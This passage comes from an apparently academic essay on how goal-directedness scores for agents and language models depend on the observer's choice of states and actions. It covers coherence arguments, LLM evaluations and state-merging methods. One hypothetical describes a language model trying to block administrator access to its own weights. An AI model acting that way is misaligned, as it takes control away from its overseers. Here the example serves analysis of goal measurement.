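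MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this problem for a system's own actions and note that it would make a language model's score against its own text uninformative. Strictly, the utility has to depend on the situation as well as the action, for the same reason that the faultless mouse scored 0 when the target recorded only which end of the corridor it finished at.

Their remedy is to leave the system's actions out of the target variables and use, for example, the states of the MDP. They mention penalising complex utility functions as an alternative. But their definition allows any utility function of the chosen variables. If these variables are the four rooms that the robot reaches, one allowed function gives a utility of 1 to the sequence B, A, B, A and 0 to all other sequences. Pacing then scores 2.77 again, because the robot's actions can be inferred from the rooms even though they are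 not in the target. To prevent this, the observer must also require each room to have the same utility at every step.

In CliffWorld, where the candidates were utility functions over states, MacDermott and colleagues also scored ε-greedy agents.

| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

At ε = 0.1, being free to choose a utility function raised the score more than tenfold, even without actions in the target. This may be because a soft-optimal agent rarely makes a serious mistake, while the real agent was as likely to make one beside the cliff as anywhere else, so the true reward predicted its behaviour poorly. Choosing the utility function did not help much when the agent was close to random. A harder test would be a deterministic policy with an arbitrary action in each square. Such a policy is predictable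 but has no evident goal, so a high score would have to come from the choice of utility function.

### Coherence and circular journeys

The result about histories is also central to a dispute over whether advanced AI will pursue goals. According to coherence arguments, an agent whose preferences break certain axioms will sometimes act against its own interests, and an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms behaves as if it maximised expected utility. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that sufficiently optimised agents will therefore appear coherent. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that coherence does not entail goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reduces his argument to two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising some utility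 function therefore does not make a system goal-directed.

The argument is valid, but whether its first premise is true depends on what the utility function is defined over. Pacing maximises some utility function over histories, but it maximises a utility function over the two rooms only if the rooms are equally good, in which case every policy does.

Richard Ngo examines this choice in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). The axioms concern an agent's preferences at a single moment between outcomes, only one of which will happen. To apply them to behaviour over time, we have to decide what the outcomes are. Ngo uses Yudkowsky's example of a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. These choices are incoherent if the outcomes are states of the world at one instant and the traveller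 could have stayed in any of the cities. But if the outcomes are whole trajectories of the world, the traveller may enjoy going round in a circle, and no behaviour can be incoherent.

Ngo points out that no coherence theorem requires an agent to care about states, and that some reasonable goals concern trajectories. For example, an author might want at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. The state of the world in any one year might not show whether she has succeeded, because records of earlier readers may be missing or false. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song. Playing the last note with a false memory of having played the rest would not satisfy her. Patrolling is a similar goal, since a guard has to visit both rooms. If our robot is a guard, it scores 0 because rewards on rooms cover too narrow a range of goals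 to include patrolling.

Rewards on moves widen that range, but they still cannot express some simple tasks. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel and colleagues ask which tasks a reward can express when it has no access to the earlier history. One example is the rule "do the same thing in both rooms", which a robot can follow by always staying or always leaving. If both of these policies are optimal, then staying and leaving must be equally good in each room. Settling in one room, by staying there and leaving the other, is then also optimal, although it breaks the rule. So no reward on rooms or moves makes only the two correct policies optimal, but if the robot remembers its last action, a reward for repeating it works. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts with preferences over histories, so it does not have to choose between states and moves at the outset, and introduces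 an axiom that covers discounted, average and episodic rewards.

These examples are a good reason to put some memory in the state. But Ngo also argues that real states already contain too much memory for the coherence test to work. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, remembers the journey and may be sunburnt, so her state is not quite the same as when she left. If every difference counts, each of her choices is between new outcomes, and no two choices can conflict. We ignore such details when we judge people, but the axioms include no rule for which details to ignore. For example, someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts it a second later seems inconsistent to us, even though they remember the first offer when they get the second.

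Ngo concludes that we should replace formal coherence with Shah's informal, openly subjective notion of goal-directedness. He later added that he was no longer confident in his two definitions but still stood by the post's general argument. The point about the robot's states does not depend on the details of those definitions. An observer who records the battery level to the nearest hundredth of a per cent has in effect added a clock, without intending to say anything about the robot's goals.

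### Replies from Grace and Wentworth

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, objects that Shah's argument concerns what is logically possible, while the debate about AI concerns what is likely. Coherence can make some behaviour more probable without ruling anything out. The reward-sampling score is one way to quantify this. Pacing is possible under both ways of assigning rewards, but it is optimal with probability 0 when rewards are on rooms and 7/24 when they are on moves. This supports Grace's distinction, although the probabilities depend on the encoding.

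She also objects that a system can be internally incoherent even when an observer can rationalise what it does. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, adds morning classes for $2 more, then saves $1 by giving up the right to use the gym except in the evening. The program could have wanted exactly this sequence. But if it really wants a good membership and money for its user, and weighs them inconsistently, both the program and the people who built it have a reason to change it. Grace expects such changes usually to reduce waste and so make systems more goal-directed, and rarely to produce a system that wants one particular series of twitches for its own sake.

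She does not claim that advanced AI will therefore be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the pressure is. She notes that humans are still incoherent on the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people violate the axioms.

Neither score can measure the difference this objection describes. Suppose one pacing robot is on patrol, and another has two control programs that take turns, one steering it toward A and the other toward B. If the two robots have the same policy, they get the same score under every encoding. Grace would expect the second robot to change if it could notice the conflict, but an observer would have to look inside the robot to predict that.

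Wentworth defends coherence arguments by restricting the utility function. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers a deterministic MDP that runs for a fixed number of steps and in which only the final state has value. If all final states are equally valuable, every policy is optimal, so the theorem excludes that case. Some policies are not optimal in any other case, and the theorem identifies them by their conflicting choices.

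Suppose that at some step a policy could move to either X or Y from each of two states, and it picks X from one and Y from the other. If the policy is optimal, the best final state reachable from X must be as valuable as the best one reachable from Y. The policy's paths from X and Y end in such best states, so the two final states it reaches must have equal value. If these equalities link all the final states, they must all be equally valuable, and the theorem rules out the policy.

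Pacing is one of them. After four decisions, a robot that started in A is back in A, and one that started in B is back in B. Each could have ended in the other room, so both rooms must be equally valuable. A clock does not change this, because all the final states occur at the same time. If we consider only a robot that starts in A, its behaviour is consistent with wanting to finish there, and MEG gives it 0.69. The conflict appears only when we also consider a start in B.

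Rewards must be restricted to final states, because large enough rewards at earlier steps would make any policy optimal. Coherence is therefore a nontrivial requirement when an agent acts now for the sake of a distant outcome. The theorem extends to approximately optimal policies, but its proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state.

It also assumes that different routes can lead to the same state. If every state records its history, different routes never lead to the same state, so no two choices conflict, and every deterministic policy is optimal for some unequal values of the final states. This is Ngo's point about the traveller's memories, and it still holds when only final states are assigned values.

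### A rule against rewarding actions

Adding an odometer that counts the robot's crossings to the state is enough to restore the maximum score, even without the full history. If the robot can cross at most four times, it reaches a reading of 4 only by crossing at every opportunity. A utility that depends only on the final reading can therefore make pacing uniquely optimal from either room and give it the maximum score of 2.77. Carpet wear or remaining battery charge could serve as the odometer. Enlarging the state can thus raise the same behaviour's score from 0 to the maximum.

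In a finished MDP, a rule against rewarding actions is easy to state, because the model lists actions separately from states. The difficulty comes earlier, when the observer decides what the states record. Banning every trace of an action would go too far, because a lit lamp is a trace of the robot switching it on and may also be the robot's goal. An odometer reading is a lasting effect of the robot's actions too. Anyone who treats the lamp as a possible goal but the odometer as a mere record has already made a choice of encoding by deciding which effects matter.

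Wentworth's restriction is a partial exception. Applied to the robot, it would allow only the state of the world an hour after the last decision to have value. This rule doesn't mention actions or depend on the length of a time step. It rules out rewards for moving as such and for being in the right room at the right moment. But it also rules out the musician's goal, unless the final state includes a reliable recording of the song, and a state that can include such a recording can also include an odometer reading.

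## A language model scored by token, by message or by task

A language model's text records its actions much more fully than the robot's odometer records the robot's, because everything the model writes stays in the text it uses to compute what comes next. The model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Treating the text so far as the state and each token as an action seems ideal for MEG, because the model supplies the policy's exact probabilities, although people rarely mean a single token when they speak of an action.

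Suppose a customer asks a shop's language model for a refund. The reply has 200 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000. It can mean one of four things: the shop grants the refund, refuses it, asks for a receipt, or passes the customer to staff. The table gives the highest possible MEG for four ways of recording the reply. This maximum is the logarithm of the number of actions, summed over time steps. The figures assume four characters per token and 100 different characters.

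| What counts as one action | Options | Decisions | Highest possible MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character | 100 | 800 | 3,684 |
| A token | 100,000 | 200 | 2,303 (11.5 per token) |
| The message | 4 | 1 | 1.39 |
| The whole task, as success or failure | 2 | 1 | 0.69 |

The last row generously treats success as an action, although success is an outcome that nobody can simply choose. If the only action is "handle the request", the maximum score is log 1 = 0. If the actions are all the ways of handling the request from start to finish, the score is undefined until someone lists them.

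### What a score over tokens measures

Scoring a system against its own actions measures only how predictable those actions are, so MacDermott and colleagues see little insight in scoring a language model against its own text. A model that always sends the same 200 tokens scores 2,303, regardless of their content. If the model instead picks its 200 tokens with some randomness, at an average entropy of one nat per token, it scores 2,103. An engineer could raise the score by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls this randomness, even if the shop's customers got the same decisions as before.

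The meaning of the reply is a more sensible target. Adding a token has a deterministic result, so choosing 200 tokens amounts to choosing one of 10^1000 strings, just as the mouse's steps amounted to choosing one walk. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish. Suppose 10^200 of them express each of the four meanings, which is how many there would be if a writer had ten acceptable tokens at every position. Choosing tokens uniformly at random then produces any given meaning with probability 10^−800.

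A model that always grants the refund scores 800 · log 10, or 1,842.1. A model that picks one of the four meanings at random for each customer scores 1,840.7. The difference is log 4, the same as when the message is the action and the models score 1.39 and 0. Both models get the other 1,840.7 nats for writing intelligible English.

Ten acceptable tokens is a guess, but it cancels out of the difference in scores as long as every meaning has equally many wordings. If refusals had a hundred times as many wordings as grants, a model that always refused would score 4.6 nats less than one that always granted. Length matters more, because each extra token adds 9.2 nats under the same guess. The model that chooses at random therefore scores higher than the consistent one if its replies are one token longer.

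### Grouping strings by meaning

An observer who treats messages as actions has to decide which strings mean the same thing. Researchers who study made-up answers face a similar problem, since a model may word one answer in many ways. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used semantic entropy to detect such answers. They sampled several answers to a question and grouped any two that implied each other. They then added up the probabilities in each group and computed the entropy over groups instead of strings, so that ten wordings of one answer would have an entropy of 0.

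In MEG, the same grouping would also change the baseline, from random typing to a random choice among meanings. But sampling finds only the meanings that the model uses. Suppose one model always grants refunds, and another grants nine in ten and refuses the rest. If the list of actions includes only sampled meanings, the first model has one option and scores 0, while the second has two and scores 0.37. With all four meanings on the list, they score 1.39 and 1.06. The samples estimate the policy well, but someone has to add to the list the replies that the model could have sent but never did.

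The test of mutual implication can also separate messages that differ only in detail, much as the mouse's actions can be split by left and right paw. "You will get a refund by Friday" implies "You will get a refund", but the reverse does not hold, so the two belong in separate groups. If the shop's model can promise a refund by any of five weekdays, five of the eight possible meanings grant one. A model that always grants the refund then scores log(8/5), or 0.47, instead of 1.39.

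### Training on one token, ten or all of them

Xu and Rivera avoid listing strings by training a classifier, as they did for their ten-state MDPs and the taxi. In 2024 they applied the idea to Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model from Meta. They fine-tuned copies of it on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Their "dense" training penalised the model's errors at every token, and their "sparse" training penalised errors at only one or ten random tokens. They then trained a classifier to distinguish the dense copies from the sparse ones by their activations, the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text.

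Xu and Rivera tested the classifiers on copies that they had fine-tuned on Orca, a different set of mathematics problems. One classifier, trained on one-token and all-token copies, placed ten-token copies between the two. Another, trained on ten-token and all-token copies, rated one-token copies as sparser than either. Accuracy for dense training was above 70 per cent, and repeating the experiments with a different random seed made almost no difference.

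The classifiers evidently detect something that is still there when the dataset changes. Xu and Rivera warn that it could be a side effect of their fine-tuning process, and that they have not shown that the results hold for other kinds of model.

There is also reason to doubt that the classifiers detect goals. In an MDP with sparse rewards, a good policy has to plan a route to the few rewarded states. In this experiment the states are positions in a text that someone has already written, and the model's prediction at position 50 doesn't change the token at position 51, so there is no route to plan. If the training picks a new random position each time, the one-token penalty is on average equal to the penalty over all tokens. Both kinds of training then push the model towards the same predictions, but the sparse kind is noisier, and the classifiers may have learned to recognise that noise.

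It is not entirely clear what the sparse penalty was, because Xu and Rivera mostly refer to random tokens but in places to the last ones. Training on the last tokens alone would be closer to training on a goal, because a GSM8K solution ends with the answer. Their printed code also selects the predictions and the correct tokens in two separate calls, which would mismatch them unless both calls select the same positions.

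Another result depends on the size of an action. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers, one of which people preferred. The one-token classifier recognised DPO training as sparse with about 66 per cent accuracy. Xu and Rivera tentatively take this as confirmation, since DPO gives one training signal per sequence of text. That signal is sparse if each token is an action, because an answer may contain perhaps 200 tokens, but it is as dense as possible if the whole answer is one action. Xu and Rivera don't report testing words, sentences or whole answers as actions.

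### An objection from Rajcic and Søgaard

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a classifier can find goals inside a network. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, because many different sets of weights can serve the same goal.

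The experiment tests the claim only indirectly. It used no language models, and Xu and Rivera's classifiers worked from activations instead of weights. The weights of a small network also determine which task it performs, since anyone could identify the task by running the network. The classifiers therefore failed to extract information that was available.

Their objection about the level of detail in a goal is stronger. They imagine a language model that tries to block administrator access to its own weights, and ask how an observer could tell this goal from the same goal with an extra condition. Suppose the extra condition is blocking access within a minute, and the model always meets it. If the result of each action is certain, MEG is higher for the more detailed goal, as it was for the mouse that wanted one hole instead of several. Adding more conditions that the model happens to meet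 can raise the score again, so choosing the goal with the highest MEG would favour needless detail.

Rajcic and Søgaard would rather observe agents in realistic simulations, looking for features such as persistence without assuming any particular goal. A simulation still needs a set of actions and a time step, and how persistent an agent looks may depend on both.

### Building towers with commands

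*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* allows for a model's abilities by using the score

(actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

A score of 1 means that the model did as well as its abilities allow, even if it did badly.

The models work with three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. An action is a command, such as measuring block a or stacking a on b, and a step ends when the environment replies. The model may write any amount of reasoning before a command, but the reasoning doesn't count as an action. In one task the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using measurements with a typical error of 10 per cent. In another it is given the heights and has to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. A third task adds the building, with a 20 per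 cent chance that a command is replaced by a random one, and a fourth combines the other three.

To estimate full ability, the evaluation first tests each model on the parts of a task separately. For the two-block tower, it measures the model's error when it only has to estimate the height of one block. It then simulates a model that makes errors of that size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

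The tests covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each combination of task and number of blocks. Most models scored below 1 on some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1, and their scores on the measuring tasks were within the margin of error of it. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and then started building without doing so.

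The score can also distinguish goal-directedness from skill. GPT-4o carried out building instructions almost perfectly in isolation, but did no better than the other models when it also had to plan the towers, so it got a lower score. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which is decent evidence that goal-directedness is a stable trait, at least in this environment and for these models, which newer ones have since replaced.

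The formula does not include the logarithm of the number of actions, so a large vocabulary cannot inflate the score by thousands. The list of actions still affects random performance, however. The definition describes a baseline that picks actions uniformly at random, but the simulation for the two-block tower picks two random blocks and adds their heights, so it samples finished towers rather than commands.

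With five blocks, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average. Suppose a model averages 17 cm and could have reached 17.3 cm. Its score is 2/2.3, or 0.87. If random commands usually left every block on the table, the baseline would be about the height of one block, 7.5 cm, and the score would be 9.5/9.8, or 0.97. The model still wastes 3 mm, but that looks less serious beside a weaker baseline. (These heights are an illustration and do not come from the evaluation.)

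The paper acknowledges that scores also depend on how the evaluator divides a task into parts. A model may seem fully goal-directed under one division and not under another. For instance, if the separate test had been to measure all five blocks, the models might have been just as hasty, which would have lowered their estimated ability and raised their scores. The main text reports results for different tasks, numbers of blocks and prompts, but none for the same towers built with a different set of commands.

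### Walking through a grid

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, in a grid world where the states were cells and the actions were four moves. Each of the model's replies was one step and contained some reasoning and the name of a move. The grids were 7 to 15 cells wide, with walls ranging from none to a full maze. Each of the 30 combinations of width and wall density had ten random grids, and the model attempted each grid ten times.

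The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3 per cent on the smallest grids to 78.7 per cent on the largest. It also fell from 100 per cent with no walls to 66.6 per cent in full mazes, but the baselines for these two figures differ. Two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so a random walker chooses an optimal move about half the time, compared with about a quarter of the time in a maze.

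Arghal and colleagues considered using token probabilities but rejected them because the model has usually settled on a move by the time it finishes reasoning, so the token that names the move has a probability close to 1. Instead, they counted how often the model made each move across its attempts. At a junction where it goes left in six attempts out of ten, this method gives an entropy of 0.67 nats, while the token probabilities would give almost 0. Both values are correct, and the choice between them depends on whether the state includes the reasoning. The move is uncertain given only the grid, but nearly certain given the grid and the reasoning.

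For MEG with a known goal, that choice would make no difference if every reply had to end in one of the four moves. Any move could then follow any reasoning, so no reasoning token would affect what the model could achieve. The soft-optimal policy would give every reasoning token the same probability, so a thousand of them would add 0 to the score.

Other tests by Arghal and colleagues show why the choice of target variables matters. When a grid contained a key but no door, the model picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of its attempts, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and only one contained a key, the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. A target that records only whether the model reaches the goal would treat these two paths as the same, so the preference can be detected only if the target includes the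 key.

Arghal and colleagues also used a small neural network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before reasoning. It got about 70 per cent of the cells right and usually placed the model and the goal near their true positions. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many errors came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than a lack of purpose. Comparing the 57.9 per cent with a chance level would help, since a move chosen without seeing the grid would be optimal on an arbitrary grid perhaps a quarter to half of the time.

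The evidence that the model uses this picture is weaker. Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 trials, although replacing them in all layers at once always did.

The reconstruction uses the same cells as the behavioural scores, so it is not an independent check on them. Arghal and colleagues leave other encodings of the grid to future work and did not repeat the behavioural tests with larger cells or longer steps. Such changes could affect the scores considerably. If errors were independent, a model that gets 78.7 per cent of single moves right would get 62 per cent of pairs right and 30 per cent of runs of five. But if only one move is correct at each step, its accuracy relative to chance would rise from about three times for single moves to about ten times for pairs.

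Researchers could calculate such figures from saved transcripts, which would keep the behaviour fixed. Running the model again with a different list of actions might change what it does as well as how it scores, because a language model gets the list in its prompt, whereas a mouse is unaffected by how an observer lists its actions.

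## Removing the dependence by merging equivalents or changing the baseline

Since the observer's list has no effect on the mouse, the mouse's score should be the same for every list that describes the same walk. One possible repair is to merge states and actions that differ only in name before calculating the score. Another is to compare the cheese-seeking mouse with the same mouse when there is no cheese, instead of with a mouse that picks from a list at random.

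### Merging what makes no difference

Researchers already merge states to make large MDPs easier to solve, and their usual test of equivalence is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both, and the same probability of moving into each class of bisimilar states. This definition refers to itself, so researchers use the grouping that merges the most states while still satisfying it. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Castro and colleagues, 2012) reports that Givan, Dean and Greig compared several notions of equivalence in 2003 and found bisimulation the most appropriate.

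Bisimulation merges states but keeps the list of actions unchanged. An MDP homomorphism, which Ravindran and Barto use for the same purpose in *Approximate Homomorphisms*, merges actions as well. It maps fine states and actions to coarse ones under the same condition on transitions that any two encodings of the same behaviour have to meet. Each fine action must also have the same reward as its coarse counterpart, but actions may translate differently in different states. Their example is a grid that is symmetrical about a diagonal. Going east from one cell and going north from its mirror image both lead one step closer to the goal, so they can count as the same action in a merged cell. If every action had to keep its name, none of the grid's cells could be merged. The mouse's "towards" is also a merged action, meaning "left" when the cheese is on the left and "right" when it is on the right.

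*Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that starts from any grouping of the states and splits it only as far as necessary. The mouse example can illustrate such a merge. The mouse has two ways of going towards the cheese, left paw first and right paw first, and one way of going away. If the floor is dusty, the final state also shows which paw led, so there are four states: the start, the cheese with a left-paw track, the cheese with a right-paw track, and the empty end. Each state's label records whether the mouse has the cheese.

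1. Group the states by label. The two cheese states form one group, and the start and the empty end form another.
2. Look for groups whose members behave differently. Two actions lead from the start to the cheese group, but none leads there from the empty end, so the start and the empty end split.
3. Look again. In both cheese states the walk is over and no action changes anything, so they stay together. Nothing else splits.
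4. In each group, merge the actions that lead to the same groups with the same probabilities. From the start, both "towards" actions become one, with a total probability of 0.8, and "away" keeps its 0.2.

This is the original two-action list, and the score is 0.19 again. The other lists for this mouse, including the one with nine ways towards the cheese, reduce to the same two actions.

An observer who needs the longer list can keep it and change the baseline instead. Ravindran and Barto "lift" a policy from the merged model to the full one by dividing each merged action's probability equally among the actions it stands for. Lifting the uniform guess gives each "towards" action a probability of 1/4 and "away" 1/2. With this baseline instead of 1/3 each, the mouse also scores 0.19 on the three-action list.

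### Why the states need labels

Without the labels, the merge would wrongly start with all four states in one group. Every action would lead back to that group with certainty, so the group would never split. The start, the cheese and the empty end would become a single state with a single action, and every mouse would score log 1 = 0.

The same collapse is also a problem in reinforcement learning, where neural networks learn compact descriptions of states using bisimulation. *Towards Control-Centric Representations in Reinforcement Learning from Images* (2023) proves that if the reward is always zero, giving every state the same description satisfies the training objective perfectly. According to *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), sparse or nearly constant rewards can also make a network treat different states as equivalent. *Task-Aware Exploration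 via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) addresses the problem by comparing the rewards that a trained model predicts instead of the rewards received. Under the paper's assumptions, this provably keeps some distance between states in regions where every actual reward is zero.

That remedy needs a reward signal to train the predictor, and the mouse's reward is only a hypothesis. With the reward-sampling score, two states would almost never merge, because they almost never draw equal rewards.

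In *Defining Object Types and Options Using MDP Homomorphisms*, Wolfe and Barto replace the reward with an output function, which picks out an aspect of the state that someone cares about, such as an object's location or colour. The merged model then works for any reward that depends only on this output. The output function has the same role as the target variables in MEG.

Merging keeps details outside the output if they affect the output. In one of Wolfe and Barto's tests, simulated blocks stuck to blocks of the same colour, which made them harder to lift. The output was a block's position. The algorithm kept track of which blocks matched in colour but dropped the colours themselves. That seems a sensible way to treat irrelevant detail, once someone has chosen position as the output.

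For the earlier examples, that decision determines the score. The scores in this table are illustrations calculated from the published definitions.

| Case | Labels record | What merges | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse, two ways towards the cheese (MEG) | Cheese or not | The two ways | 0.19 |
| | Cheese and leading paw | Nothing | 0.044 |
| Mouse that always enters the third of ten holes (MEG) | Third hole or not | The other nine holes | 0.69 |
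| | Which hole | Nothing | 2.30 |
| Robot choosing the room whose lamp has 100 settings (reward-sampling) | Room | The settings | 1 |
| | Room and setting | Nothing | 1.98 |
| Pacing robot with a memory of its last move (reward-sampling) | Room | The memory | 0 |
| | Room and last move | Nothing | 4.67 |

Merging can go too far, as in the example of the ten holes. If the labels record only whether the mouse is in the third hole, merging combines the other nine actions into one because they have the same effect. Finding one hole among ten then counts for no more than choosing correctly between two. For the pacing robot, if the labels record only the room, merging removes the memory, and would also remove a clock or an odometer, because none of them affects which rooms the robot can reach. This makes the score consistent, but it also rules out patrolling as a goal.

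Merging can also distort the behaviour, because the homomorphism conditions apply only to the environment, not the policy. For example, a robot that stays in each room for one extra step before crossing must remember whether it has just arrived. If the observer merges "just arrived" with "just stayed", the robot appears to leave half the time, so its regular routine looks random. To prevent this, the observer must also check that the robot acts the same way in the states being merged.

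The dependence is harder to remove for the walk towards the cheese. *SMDP Homomorphisms* extends Ravindran and Barto's framework to actions of varying length, but the conditions have to hold for each duration separately, so a four-second walk can't merge with a one-second step. If the labels record the mouse's position, nothing in the four-step record merges and the score stays at 1.73. An observer who instead lists all 16 walks as single actions can merge those that end in the same place. The walks end in five different places, so the base rate is 1/5 and the score is 0.83. Merging all the walks that miss the cheese lowers the score to 0.19.

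Merging equivalent actions within the four-step record can make the score depend on how the mouse misses the cheese, even when the labels record only whether it gets there. After one wrong turn the mouse has no time to recover, so its remaining actions all have the same result and are merged into one. If MEG counts only the distinct actions in each state, a mouse that succeeds four times in five scores 1.58 if its failures begin with the first step and 1.99 if they come on the last. Before merging, it scores 1.73 in both cases.

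### Near-duplicates and tolerances

Suppose the mouse's right paw is slightly sore, so that leading with it fails to reach the cheese one time in a thousand. The two "towards" actions now differ, so an exact merge keeps them separate and the score falls from 0.19 to about 0.044, even if the mouse never leads with its right paw. Ferns and colleagues criticise exact bisimulation for the same reason, since a tiny change in a transition probability can make equivalent states count as different.

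Their solution is to measure how far apart two states are:

d(s, s′) = max over a of ( |r(s, a) − r(s′, a)| + c · K(P(s, a), P(s′, a)) )

Here r is the reward, P gives the probabilities of the next states, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. K is the Kantorovich distance, the least average distance, measured by d, that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The distance d between two states is 0 exactly when they are bisimilar, and it changes gradually as the rewards and probabilities change.

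Even with a gradual distance between states, the score can jump, because the observer still has to decide when two states are close enough to merge. One of the procedures that Ferns and colleagues tested adds a state to a group if it is within a tolerance ε of any member. We can apply this to the room whose lamp has a dimmer with 100 levels, using brightness in place of reward. If ε is just below the distance between neighbouring levels, no levels merge, and going right scores 1.98. If ε is just above that distance, each level joins its neighbour until all 100 are in one group, and the score drops to 1. This group includes both the dimmest and brightest settings, which are 99 times as far apart as neighbouring levels.

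A tolerance also makes the best merge hard to find. One can check in polynomial time whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent, but Even-Dar and Mansour prove in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* (2003) that finding the smallest MDP within a given tolerance is NP-hard. No known method is therefore fast in every case. The distances can also be hard to compute. Ferns and colleagues' exact calculation failed on grid worlds with 100 and 196 states, although an approximation based on random sampling worked nearly as well on smaller problems.

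Ravindran and Barto merge states and actions that are only roughly alike by averaging their transitions and rewards. They also bound the value that an agent can lose by planning in the merged model:

loss ≤ (2/(1 − γ)) · ( K_r + (γ/(1 − γ)) · δ · K_p/2 )

where K_r is the largest error in a reward, K_p is the largest total error in an action's transition probabilities, and δ is the range of rewards in the merged model. In one of their examples, going east succeeds nine times in ten and going north eight times in ten. If the merged action succeeds with probability 0.85, K_p is 0.1. With accurate rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound allows a loss of up to 9, when no policy can earn more than 10. Ravindran and Barto point out that an approximate homomorphism exists between any two MDPs, so only the size of the errors makes one useful. In any case, the bound concerns the value of a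 plan. It gives no limit on how far a goal-directedness score may move, since dropping a duplicate action costs a planner nothing but can quadruple the mouse's MEG.

### States defined by what the agent can control

If someone has to choose the labels, perhaps the agent's own abilities could supply them. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, keep only information about things that an agent can control or that affect its control. A robot arm's position qualifies, and so does an obstacle in its way, but a television in the background doesn't. Formally, the state has two parts, s and e, and only s responds to actions:

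T(s′, e′ | s, e, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T_e(e′ | e)

The method estimates s by predicting actions. A neural network f maps each camera image x to one of a limited number of states. A second model takes the states at two moments, k steps apart, and predicts the first action taken between them. Training minimises −log P(a_t | f(x_t), f(x_{t+k}), k) while keeping the number of states as small as possible. Background events don't help predict the action, so training doesn't favour keeping them in the state.

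Lamb and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that moved between nine positions in front of a television, flashing lights and drinking-bird toys. The network recovered the nine positions and filtered out the distractions. A version limited to one step ahead merged three positions that were far apart, as the theory predicts. In another test, nine mazes each contained a separately controlled agent. A network trained on one agent's actions encoded that agent's position and discarded information about the other eight mazes.

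This approach removes some of the arbitrary detail in the earlier examples. A robot can't control a flickering light, so the levels of the flicker disappear, and choosing the flickering room scores 1 however sensitive the light meter is. The clock also disappears from the pacing robot's state. But the lamp setting, the odometer reading and which paw leaves a track all stay and still affect the scores, because the robot or the mouse controls them.

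The method can also discard things that matter to the agent. For example, a mouse might keep to a moving patch of shade. It can't move the shade, and the shade doesn't affect where it can walk, so the method would keep the mouse's position and drop the shade's. "Stay in the shade" could then not be defined as a goal. Lamb and colleagues say that their states are sufficient for optimal behaviour if the reward does not depend on the discarded part, but an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal cannot assume this.

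Their guarantee also requires that the controlled part of the world have finitely many states and deterministic transitions, and that the agent be able to get from any state to any other. The last condition excludes irreversible changes, such as eating the cheese. *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* (2024) gives a counterexample even to the basic method. In a small MDP, "left" and "right" have different effects in only one state, so in all the others the agent's action can't be inferred from the outcome. The method then merges states that lead to different places. Adding a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action fixes this.

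Controllability also depends on the list of actions. If "left paw first" and "right paw first" are separate actions, the track in the dust shows which one the mouse took, so the network keeps the difference between the tracks. If the observer lists only "towards", both tracks point to the same action, and the network drops the difference. The labels meant to correct the list of actions therefore partly depend on it.

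### Counting results instead of actions

In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) try to remove the effect of duplicate actions on exploration without first deciding which actions to merge. Many learning systems earn a bonus for keeping their actions random, in the hope that they will visit many different states. If several actions lead to the same state, this bonus draws the system towards that state. Baram and colleagues instead reward the entropy, or randomness, of the next state rather than that of the action.

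When transitions are deterministic, the bonus for an action changes from −log π(a | s) to

−log( π(a | s) + η(s, a) )

where η is the total probability of all the other actions that lead to the same next state. With two ways towards the cheese and one away, the action entropy is greatest, at 1.10, when each has probability 1/3. The next-state entropy is then 0.64. It reaches its maximum of 0.69 when the two "towards" actions share a probability of 1/2, which is the same baseline that lifting produced. To find duplicates, Baram and colleagues train a model to guess the action from the states before and after it. If two actions are both plausible guesses, they are redundant.

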